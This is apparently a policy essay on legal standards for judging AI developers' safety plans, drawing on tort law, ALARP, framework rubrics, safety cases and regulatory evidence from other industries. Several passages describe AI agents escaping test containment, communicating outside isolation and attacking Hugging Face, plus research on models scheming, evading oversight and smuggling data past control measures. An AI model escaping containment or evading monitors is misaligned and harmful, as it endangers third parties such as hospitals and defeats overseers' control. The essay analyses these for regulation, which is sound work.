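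### Reasonable procedures

Britain's "failure to prevent" offences make a company criminally liable when an employee, agent or other associated person commits a specified crime to benefit it. The company has a defence if it proves that it had suitable prevention procedures. The Bribery Act 2010 requires "adequate" procedures, while a 2017 law on facilitating tax evasion requires procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances. The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, also uses the "reasonable" test. It carries an unlimited fine and applies to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

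Government guidance on the fraud offence has six headings: commitment from the top, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, checks on business partners, communication, and monitoring. Following it does not guarantee an acquittal, because a jury decides whether the procedures were reasonable. Juries rarely make that decision, since large companies accused of failing to prevent bribery have usually settled. In a 2018 jury trial, the small refurbishment firm Skansen Interiors argued that a company its size did not need elaborate rules against bribery. The jury convicted it, although the firm had reported the bribes itself.

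The defence gives companies a strong reason to keep records of training and risk assessments, but they cannot find out in advance whether their procedures are good enough. A company with no procedures also commits no offence until somebody commits a crime. Applying this model to AI would probably require a new offence, such as failing to prevent an AI system from hacking, because an AI agent is not legally a person who can commit fraud or bribery.

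### One plan under five standards

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to spend a year testing a model with strong hacking ability. A software filter is supposed to keep the model's agents off the internet. The developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that agents will escape during the year and disable a group of hospitals, killing about 60 people and costing society $10 billion, including a monetary value for the deaths. It could reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000 by spending $15 million to run the tests on physically separate machines, but decides not to.

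Under the plan, staff must stop every agent within 30 minutes of an alert and warn affected organisations within an hour. In a surprise drill, they stop the agents in 20 minutes but take nine hours to reach the affected hospitals, because the contact list is out of date. The developer can shut down the tests without interrupting its commercial service. It has trained its staff, a senior executive has approved the risk assessment, and rivals take similar precautions.

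The separate machines would prevent an expected loss of $9 million (0.0009 × $10 billion) but cost $15 million, so Hand's formula does not require them. ALARP would require them, because the cost is only 1.7 times the benefit, which is below HSE's lowest factor for risks to the public. The 1 in 1,000 chance is also five times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people, though that limit may not apply to AI.

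| Standard | Who decides, and when | Separate machines | Failed drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A court, usually after harm | Not required | Evidence of negligence, since a correct contact list costs almost nothing |
| ALARP | A regulator, before the tests | Required | The developer must fix the list as well |
| Reasonable assurance | A regulator, before the tests and after each exercise | Not required as such | No permission until a drill succeeds |
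| Credible | Two agencies, at each review | Not considered, since they assume an escape | The developer must correct the deficiency by a deadline |
| Reasonable procedures | A jury, after a crime | Probably not required if rivals do without them | Evidence against the company if an escape leads to a crime |

If the developer updates its contact list and repeats the drill successfully, it probably satisfies every standard except ALARP. If it buys the machines and ignores the drill, it removes most of the risk but still fails the nuclear standard. The nuclear and banking standards were designed for emergency response, so a law that adopted only one of them would need another standard for preventing the escape.

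The timing of a judgment matters as much as the judgment itself. A British-style regulator or the NRC could delay the tests, while banking regulators would let them continue as the developer corrected its plan. A jury applying the "reasonable procedures" standard would hear of the drill only if something went wrong.

### When nobody knows the probability

The developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is the least reliable number in the example, because too few disasters of this kind have happened to measure their frequency. Honest experts might put the chance anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Even if they agree on everything else, including that the machines remove 90% of the risk, the answer from Hand's formula depends on whose estimate is used.

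| Chance of disaster during the year | Expected loss the machines prevent | Does Hand's formula require them at $15 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $90,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9 million | No |
| 1 in 600 | $15 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $90 million | Yes |

The formula still gives a clear answer in extreme cases. An equally effective precaution that cost $50,000 would be worth buying anywhere in the range, and one that cost $100 million would not be worth buying anywhere in it. But the formula gives no clear answer for precautions costing between $90,000 and $90 million, which probably include most of those a developer and a regulator would argue about.

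Taking a middle value does not solve the problem. Suppose the experts think each tenfold step in the range is equally likely. The middle value is then about 1 in 3,200, and at that probability the machines would prevent an expected loss of $2.8 million. The average is about 1 in 690, because the few high probabilities pull it up, and the machines would then prevent an expected loss of $13 million. The average is the better figure for comparing costs with expected losses, but it depends heavily on the top of the range. If the experts raised their upper estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the machines would be worth buying.

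ALARP has the same problem. With HSE's factor of ten, the developer would have to buy the machines if the chance of disaster was above 1 in 6,000, which is also inside the range. But the burden of proof then decides the outcome. Under ALARP, a developer that cannot show gross disproportion has to take the precaution, while under reasonable care, a plaintiff who cannot show that the precaution was worthwhile usually loses. HSE also expects companies to test how sensitive their conclusions are to their assumptions, especially if they are using the calculation to avoid spending money.

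Better evidence could narrow the range. The roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted would help to estimate how often agents escape from a test. They are much weaker evidence of how often an escape would lead to a disaster, because none of them did.

### Grading the companies' frameworks

Several groups have tried to judge AI plans without waiting for a court. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two rubrics published in 2024. One has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and the other has nine. The papers that proposed them did not apply them to real frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit.

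The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. For every criterion, a researcher scored the framework from 0% to 100%, quoted the relevant passage and explained the score. Other researchers then checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

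Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the industry's best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%. Under a test like SB 1047's, which would have compared developers with each other, a framework could therefore have been among the best in the industry and still have fallen well short of one that combined the best provisions companies had already written.

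Companies scored lowest on the information most needed to judge whether a plan is adequate. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and no company published estimates of the probability or severity of its risk scenarios. HSE could not apply its limits to such documents because they contain no risk estimates to compare with the limits.

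Stelling and colleagues gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how close it is to being safe. A company could score well with thresholds that were far too high. The researchers also could not tell whether companies kept their commitments. xAI, for example, had promised to publish evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. A company with strong but undocumented practices would score badly.

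The ranking also depends on what graders choose to measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers much more than frameworks. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The study assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its promise to pause.

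A rubric is therefore better at finding omissions than at deciding whether a plan is good enough. A regulator could use one to send back a framework that doesn't specify who can stop a test. Setting a pass mark of, say, 50% would be a mistake, because a company with no shutdown procedure could make up the points by documenting its board committees thoroughly.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case requires more of a developer than a rubric does, because the developer must connect its evidence to a conclusion. Researchers have started to adapt the method to AI. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, controls would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, or the model is unlikely to try.

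The first argument is the easiest to test and the first to stop holding. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They tested whether models could get around oversight and understand their own situation well enough to scheme against their developer, and found that the models of the time were not capable enough to be a serious danger. An equivalent argument about hacking would not hold for the models that attacked Hugging Face.

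Developers of such models have to rely on controls. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, works through an example in which a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team tests the controls by building models that try to steal data in a copy of the working environment. The company must then defend three claims: that the red team brought out the models' full ability to steal data, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

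The Hugging Face attack illustrates how the second claim can fail. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages. If a red team had tested the controls against one agent at a time, its results would have been accurate for isolated agents but not for agents that were communicating. An inspector who asked what would have to be true for the test to represent real use might have caught this mismatch before the attack.

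Safeguards against human misuse need a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) measures how much effort a red team needs to defeat a model's safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up. Red-team effort can be measured (testers spent 1,375 hours on GPT-5.3-Codex), but estimates of how many determined attackers there are, and what they would do with the model, are largely guesswork.

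Anthropic has partly put such arguments into practice. In October 2025 it published a pilot report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with all the reasoning. In disputing parts of the reasoning, METR did what the Nimrod's auditors did not, although it had no power to withhold approval. Anthropic published another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

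### What regulators can test now

Regulators could already test several parts of a plan for running dangerous evaluations. They could check whether test machines have any route to the internet, and hire a red team to look for one. They could set off an unannounced alert and time how long staff take to stop every agent, as in a nuclear exercise, and ask the person on call at 3 a.m. whether they have the authority to stop a test and whom they would phone at an affected company. These checks don't require estimating how likely a catastrophe is, and several would have been relevant to OpenAI's response on 27 June.

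Measuring a model's abilities is harder, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy showed. A model may fail a test only because the testers did not elicit its best performance, so an adequacy standard has to specify who bears the risk of that uncertainty.

People must still judge how likely a disaster is, whether a developer has overlooked a danger and how much risk the public should accept. Better evidence can help experts with the first two judgements, but the third is political. Parliament discussed the risk at Canvey Island, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. The state AI laws of 2025 and 2026 leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

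## Do mandatory plans change conduct?

A company can write an excellent plan, satisfy the regulator and carry on as before. Few engineers at the Nimrods' base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. The best evidence on whether planning rules change what companies do comes from the regulation of pollution, food and chemicals, where American governments began requiring plans in the 1990s.

### When planning rules should work

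The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out the main theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and governments can step in at each stage. A government can make the company study its own pollution and plan to cut it, require a particular filter on a chimney, or cap the pollution that leaves the chimney.

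A cap works only if officials can easily measure the result, and a required technology works only if companies are alike and their methods are stable. Planning rules make most sense when neither condition holds. Chemical plants are an example, because each is different and accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. Frontier AI developers resemble each other more than chemical plants do, but their technology changes every few months, and officials cannot measure results by counting catastrophes that have not happened.

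Planning rules can also discourage planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so the company will go ahead if it costs less than that. Now suppose the law forces companies to do whatever their plans recommend, and there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal a safeguard that costs the company $2 million and benefits only the public. The exercise is now worth minus $100,000 to the company, so the company will skip it.

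Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the right rule depends on whether carrying out a plan would benefit the company. If a company would profit from carrying out a plan but would not write one on its own, the government only has to require the plan. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, companies must write plans but need not follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. If the safeguards cost the company more than they save, the government has to enforce both the writing of the plan and its implementation. Otherwise companies will write plans that minimise their own costs.

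Some AI safeguards protect the developer itself. A developer loses a valuable asset if somebody steals its model weights, so requiring it to study that risk may be enough to get it to protect them. Other safeguards, such as running dangerous tests on physically separate machines, mostly protect other people, like the hospitals that escaped AI agents might attack. SB 53 enforces both planning and follow-through, but a developer can avoid paying for the separate machines by leaving them out of its framework.

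The theory also implies that having officials approve plans in advance helps when nobody can say beforehand what a good plan contains, or when companies have reason to hide what they find. Both are true of frontier AI. The main argument against advance approval is cost. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), short of money, checked fish processors' plans only during inspections, while Canada's better-funded regulator approved them first. American chemical safety rules covered more than 15,000 facilities under one agency and 25,000 under another. The state AI laws cover so few companies that this argument is much weaker for them.

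Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum (2025) later applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that fixed rules cannot anticipate everything AI will do, and that the law should instead make companies supervise their systems continuously. One of their examples is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing. They would also tighten the rules for systems with a bad record, to the point of requiring official approval of the plan. By that reasoning, a developer whose agents had already escaped might need approval that its rivals did not. Coglianese and Crum also warn that without audits, companies will "go through the motions".

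### Pollution, food and chemicals

The strongest test of the theory is the economist Lori Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007). Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and the study used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants under those laws with plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. According to later summaries of the study, the extra reduction was roughly 30% and faded about six years after a state passed its law.

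The comparison group matters because pollution was falling in many places. Massachusetts partly credited its law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but much of New England also beat the national average without a comparable law. The effect also faded, perhaps because companies found the cheap improvements first and then ran out. One would expect this from a law that makes companies look for savings but does not make them pay for anything expensive.

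The result is harder to interpret because plants report their own releases. A plant may report more pollution than before because it has started measuring carefully, or less because it fears attention. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another analysis of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

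Evidence from other industries is weaker. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ordered meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point, and record what they did when they exceeded it. Salmonella then became less common in every type of meat the department reported on. However, the same reform introduced salmonella tests with maximum levels, so the tests, not the plans, may have caused the decline. In 2000 and 2001, officials reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. If those plants were typical, either poor plans still helped or something else caused the decline. Coglianese and Crum also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that linked a similar rule for fruit juice to fewer illnesses.

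Large accidents at chemical plants are rare, so researchers have few cases to study. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but much of that fall could have happened before planning rules had any effect. The workplace safety agency adopted its rule in 1992, and the environmental agency adopted one in 1996.

| Planning rule | Comparison | Result | Period | Main weakness |
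|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals, 14 states | Plants in other states | Releases fell by roughly 30% more | About six years | Plants report their own releases |
| Toxic chemicals, Massachusetts | Before and after | Chemical use fell 41%, emissions 87% | 1990–1999 | Neighbouring states improved too |
| Meat and poultry | Before and after | Salmonella 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product | The rule's first few years | Salmonella limits came in the same reform |
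| Chemical accidents | Before and after | Damage claims fell 40% | 1987–1997 | The period began five years before the first rule |

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 review for American regulators, concluded that there was a lack of systematic research on which kinds of rules work. Planning rules seem able to change routine conduct that officials can measure, at least for a few years. None of these studies measured whether plans prevent rare disasters, which is the purpose of the AI laws.

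### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events that nobody had experience of managing, including the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Planners often believed in these plans, but the plans served mainly to persuade the public, officials and the organisations that produced them that the danger was under control. Planners commonly did this by treating unfamiliar events as familiar ones. For example, they treated moving millions of people before a nuclear war as an unusually busy rush hour.

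One of Clarke's cases was the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Under the oil companies' plan, response equipment was supposed to reach a spill within five hours, but it took about 14.

In 2009, BP filed a spill plan of nearly 600 pages for the Gulf of Mexico, and the federal regulator approved it. The plan listed walruses and sea otters among the animals to protect, though neither lives in the Gulf, and a scientist it named as an expert had died in 2005. In June 2010, members of Congress found that other major oil companies had nearly identical plans, several of which also listed walruses, because the same contractor had helped to write them.

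The plan's estimate of how much oil BP could collect did more damage than its famous mention of walruses. BP claimed that it could recover almost 500,000 barrels a day, about double the daily flow in its worst-case scenario. Federal rules let companies calculate this figure from the rated capacity of their skimming equipment, regardless of how much it could collect at sea. After the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, the well leaked for 87 days. Skimmers collected about 150,000 barrels in total, less than a third of what BP had said it could recover in a day and about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels that the government estimated had leaked. BP also had no proven way to cap a well a mile underwater, so its engineers had to devise one during the spill.

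An official could have noticed the mistaken reference to walruses by reading the plan, but only a trial at sea would have shown that the recovery figure was wrong. AI frameworks contain similar claims. A developer may write that it can find and stop every copy of an escaped agent, and a reader can't tell from that sentence whether anybody has tried.

### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published a ranking of how well 195 countries had prepared for epidemics. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had a published plan. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th.

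Covid-19 began to spread within months. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported about 2,500 deaths per million people and New Zealand about ten. New Zealand is a remote country that closed its border, so comparing the two proves little, but wider comparisons also cast doubt on the index. Tess Aitken and colleagues reported in 2020 that countries with higher scores had more cases and deaths.

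Those early comparisons had two serious flaws. Countries with good laboratories score well on preparedness and also detect more of their Covid deaths. Rich countries also score well, and they have older populations, whom the virus was much more likely to kill. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated true infections in 177 countries and adjusted for age. It still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly associated with low infection rates.

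Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a different answer in 2023. They compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, across 183 countries and adjusted for age. On this measure, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, although the United States did much worse than expected from its score. Some members of the team had helped to create the index. Many poorer countries also do not register deaths reliably, so their figures come from statistical models. The choice of outcome and adjustments therefore determines whether higher scores appear to go with fewer deaths, more deaths or no difference.

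The index's defenders can say that it measured the capacity to respond, and that some governments failed to use theirs. That is a reasonable defence of the index, but it does little to defend written plans, because a plan is supposed to make an organisation use its capacity.

The same difficulty affects rankings of AI frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the second-highest score of 12 companies, and about seven months after they published the scores, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This could mean that the scores are a poor indicator of conduct. But OpenAI may also have run more dangerous tests than lower-scoring companies, or disclosed more of what went wrong, just as countries with good laboratories reported more Covid deaths.

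### What separated plans that worked

South Korea's response to Covid is a good example of a plan that worked. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its disease specialists rehearsed a scenario in which a family fell ill with an unidentified pneumonia after visiting China. Weeks later they faced almost exactly that, and they had a test in use by early February.

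Rehearsal helped Britain much less, because officials did not act on most of its lessons. In 2016 they simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country could not cope with an extreme one. The public inquiry into Covid found that by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

Whether a plan works also depends on funding and on attention to smaller failures. BP's refinery at Texas City had been under the federal process-safety rule for 13 years when it exploded in 2005, killing 15 workers. Federal investigators found that BP had ordered deep budget cuts at its refineries, and that flammable material had escaped from the same part of the plant eight times in the preceding decade without proper investigation. OpenAI likewise had weeks of warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face.

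Regulators also need resources. Coglianese and Lazer report that USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant but could only check whether staff followed the plant's plan, and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans they already had. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and in about half of its inspections the production line it had chosen was not running, so inspectors read the paperwork instead.

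After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required the oil industry in Prince William Sound to pay for ongoing scrutiny by a council of local residents, including fishing communities, which reviews spill plans and watches drills. The Sound has not had another spill of that size, but such spills were rare before, so this is only weak evidence that the council works. Still, its members have a stronger interest in finding faults than a contractor that sells the same plan to several companies.

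Rehearsal, money, learning from small failures and outside challenge are plausible explanations for why some plans work and others fail. But the evidence usually comes from investigations after disasters, which find these things missing. Many organisations with untested plans and thin budgets never have a disaster, and nobody investigates them. The cases are good grounds for requiring drills, which are cheap, but it is less clear from them how much difference drills make.

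### AI frameworks before and after the laws

Publishing a framework was common before any law required it. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU Code may have prompted some of the later frameworks, but we can't separate its influence from that of the Seoul pledges using the count alone.

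The best before-and-after evidence concerns how companies revise their frameworks. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. He checked whether readers could learn of each meaningful change from the company's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Eight revisions had such an account. Under a strict test, which required the account to identify the change and its direction, 64% of changes were silent. Under a looser test, which required only a mention of the general subject, 30% were silent.

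Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies stayed silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of improvements. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by citing a doubling of the pace of AI research. It removed the doubling figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, but the share of silent changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect in 2026 and 67% in the five after it. Zhu does not claim that the law had no effect, and his figures could not support that claim because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

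The coding is also less certain than the precise percentages suggest. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and nobody besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were meaningful but less well on whether a company had announced them. Zhu's broader findings held when he changed the models.

Some of the changes in 2026 look like responses to the law. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises, in nearly the same words as SB 53, to publish its reasons for any material update within 30 days. The framework's list of changes describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the state's bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier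 AI Systems*. xAI made 44 meaningful changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of them. SB 53 required one only if that document is xAI's statutory framework.

All of this evidence comes from documents, so it doesn't show whether companies changed their conduct. A company can weaken a promise it was already breaking, or drop a promise and keep doing what it had promised. The Code of Practice is even harder for outsiders to study because signatories need not publish their full frameworks, but the AI Office receives every update and could repeat Zhu's exercise.

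No published study has measured whether these laws lead developers to test more, stop dangerous runs sooner or spend more on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors in, but they did so after the summer's attacks and, in OpenAI's case, when several states were already suing, so the law is only one possible cause.

### A study that could measure conduct

Bennear's method would not work for AI. She compared plants in states with planning laws to plants in states without them. But the three state AI laws apply to any large developer whose models people in those states can use. In practice that means every large developer, so there are no similar companies outside the laws to compare them with.

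Researchers could instead compare different risks within the same company. SB 53 covers serious cyberattacks but not political persuasion. For each model released since 2024, they could record how many hours staff spent testing for each risk, whether outsiders took part, and how often the company delayed a release to add safeguards. If testing for cyberattacks rose from 400 hours per model to 900 and testing for persuasion rose from 200 to 450, both would have grown by the same proportion, and the law would probably not be the cause. A much larger rise in testing for the covered risks would suggest that the law had an effect. Researchers would also have to check whether companies had moved staff from the uncovered risks to the covered ones, which would exaggerate that effect.

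Drills could provide stronger evidence. Suppose ten developers agreed to unannounced exercises in which a simulated alert reports that an agent has escaped. Researchers would randomly assign five to monthly drills for six months, then test all ten and time how long each took to stop every agent. If drills had no effect, the chance that the five drilled companies would be the five fastest would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five companies from ten. With so few companies, the study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one. It would also measure only the response to an escape, and companies that volunteered might already take the problem more seriously than others.

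A cheaper first step would be to score the frameworks again with the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025. Comparing those scores with the companies' records would test whether companies with better plans behave better. The records would be hard to get, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep security alerts from before the law took effect. Without those alerts, nobody can tell how quickly a developer used to respond. Illinois's auditors will start examining such records in 2028, so researchers who want a baseline for the audits have until the end of 2027 to collect one.

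## Who besides developers should bear duties?

The three state AI laws regulate only developers, but other organisations can also prevent or limit the harm a model does. For example, an AI agent that shuts down a hospital may run on a cloud provider's computers and follow the instructions of a business that rents the model. It may get in through a flaw the hospital never fixed, and a public agency may then have to move the patients.

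In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed choosing among such parties by placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff instead asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. Their version suits AI better, because a company may control a cheap safeguard without knowing that anyone needs it.

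Calabresi wrote mainly about who should pay after an accident. A legislature that imposes a preventive duty has to pick the cheapest avoider before any accident happens, and it may have good reason to impose duties on more than one party. Suppose hacking costs a country's 1,000 hospitals $500 million a year, and one developer's escaped agents cause $100 million of that. Better containment would cost the developer $15 million and prevent 90% of the damage its agents do. Prompt software updates would cost each hospital $50,000, or $50 million in total, and prevent 60% of the damage regardless of the attacker.

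If we count only the damage done by the agents, the developer is the cheapest avoider. It pays about 17 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, while the hospitals would pay 83 cents. But after the developer has acted, the hospitals still lose $410 million a year, mostly to other attackers. The updates would prevent $246 million of that, so both precautions are worth buying.

| Party | What it knows best | What it can do | Where its control ends |
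|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities | Contain tests, add safeguards, withhold the model | When others can download the model's weights |
| Cloud provider | Who is renting how much computing power | Check customers, cut off machines | It usually cannot see what a customer's agents are doing |
| Deployer | The task and the people it affects | Limit what the agent can reach, supervise it, switch it off | It cannot retrain the model |
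| Operator of the system attacked | Its own weak points | Fix flaws, keep backups, spot intruders | It cannot stop an attacker elsewhere |
| Public agency | Reports from many victims | Warn others, restore services | It usually starts after the attack does |

In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running its own agents, so there was no separate deployer, and only OpenAI could shut them down at their source.

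### Deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for developers of general-purpose models, and it also regulates "high-risk" systems according to their use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the areas covered, along with products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

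According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must use the system as the provider instructs and assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

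A deployer can also become the provider, which brings much heavier duties. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the hospital must then set up a quality management system and assess whether the chatbot meets the Act's requirements. The original provider must supply documents, information about known failures and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

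This result is strange by Calabresi's test. The hospital knows its patients and the developer knows the model, yet a sentence in the developer's terms can leave the hospital with duties it cannot meet. A sensible hospital would then abandon the project, which may be the right outcome for a chatbot that nobody designed for emergency medicine.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider that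 sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Supporters of strict rules can also object to the delay, because the exemption rewards companies that rush their products to market before December 2027.

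### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado also imposed duties on deployers, then withdrew most of them before they took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

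Under the Act, a court would have presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the whole section and any rules the attorney general made, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. Only one of the section's requirements was that the deployer's risk programme be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A separate defence covered companies that both followed a recognised framework and found and fixed their own violations, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

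This was a workable way to decide who writes the adequacy standard. Legislators set the general test, an outside body supplied the details and could update them, and companies had a reason to comply.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no duty of reasonable care, no risk programme and no presumption. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose and limitations. Deployers must notify people that a system will influence a decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a trained person who can overrule the system. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Enforcement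 may be delayed, because a federal court has barred it for a period at the joint request of the parties to a lawsuit.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to the outcomes it produces. That description is generous, because the law now requires an explanation after a bad outcome but no longer requires anyone to try to prevent one. Other law still discourages discrimination, and Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* reports that developers and deployers cannot shift responsibility for it by contract. Without that rule, a large developer could have transferred the risk to a small employer that could not reduce it.

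### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the longest record of judging plans for large digital services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to elections or children, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. In a crisis that threatens public security or health, Article 36 lets the European Commission require platforms to respond, though the platforms choose the measures.

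Article 37 requires platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditors must check compliance with Article 35, so they have to judge whether the mitigations are good enough, which Illinois's AI auditors will not do. A platform that receives anything less than a clean opinion has a month to adopt the auditors' recommendations or justify refusing them.

The Commission has acted fastest when a platform skipped its risk assessment. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them. The Commission made the withdrawal permanent and binding 105 days after opening the case, without having to prove that the app had harmed anyone.

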